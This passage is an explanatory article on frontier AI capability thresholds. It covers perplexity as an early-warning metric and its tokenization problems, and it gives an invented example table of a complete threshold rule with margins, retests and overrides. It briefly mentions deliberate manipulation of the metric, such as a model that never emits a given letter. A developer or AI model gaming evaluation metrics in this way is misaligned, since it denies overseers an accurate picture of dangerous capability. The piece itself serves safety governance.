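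Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. Developers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Ivanov made a similar adjustment. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z and so would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

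Low noise also matters less if capability changes steeply with the score, because a small error in the score could then correspond to a large error in capability. 杨 reports Pachocki's own warning that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach on a given text, and that small improvements near that minimum may bring large jumps in intelligence.

Despite these faults, perplexity could serve well as an early warning. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it a natural metric for setting limits. Developers can measure it during training with little computation and use it to decide when to run the slower and noisier tests of dangerous capabilities. It can't replace those tests, because a model with a reassuring perplexity may have become dangerous through later training.

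### What a written rule would have to contain

Whichever measure a developer chooses, someone has to write down how it works. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a policy blueprint from OpenAI and found that it specified measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors far less fully than other parts of the plan. The table gives an invented example of a complete rule for a threshold of 50%, a capability that rises by up to 2 points a month and a test of 400 tasks.

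| The rule has to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The statistic | Average share solved on 400 newly drawn tasks, one attempt each, with the strongest available scaffold |
| The looks | Every three months and before every release, ten looks in all before a review of the rule |
| The error targets | At most a 5% chance that the last scheduled test before a crossing fails to set off the trigger, and at most a 5% chance of a trigger over ten looks for a model expected to score 29% or less |
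| The margin | 15 points, so the trigger line is at 35% |
| The retest | Precautions start at once and end only if the same model scores below 33% on the original tasks and 1,600 new ones combined |
| The override | A named panel may add precautions at any time, and only the board may lift them early, with an outside evaluator's agreement and published reasons |

The margin allows 6 points for growth between tests, 4 for sampling error and 5 for under-elicitation. The under-elicitation figure is the least certain, and the developer would have to justify it with experiments on different scaffolds. The second error target covers only models well below the trigger line, because a model between 35% and 50% is meant to set off an early warning.

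The rule also has to specify the score at which the test can no longer show whether a model has crossed the threshold. If models clearly below the threshold start solving most of the tasks, the developer needs a harder set ready, and precautions should stay in force until results from that set are available.
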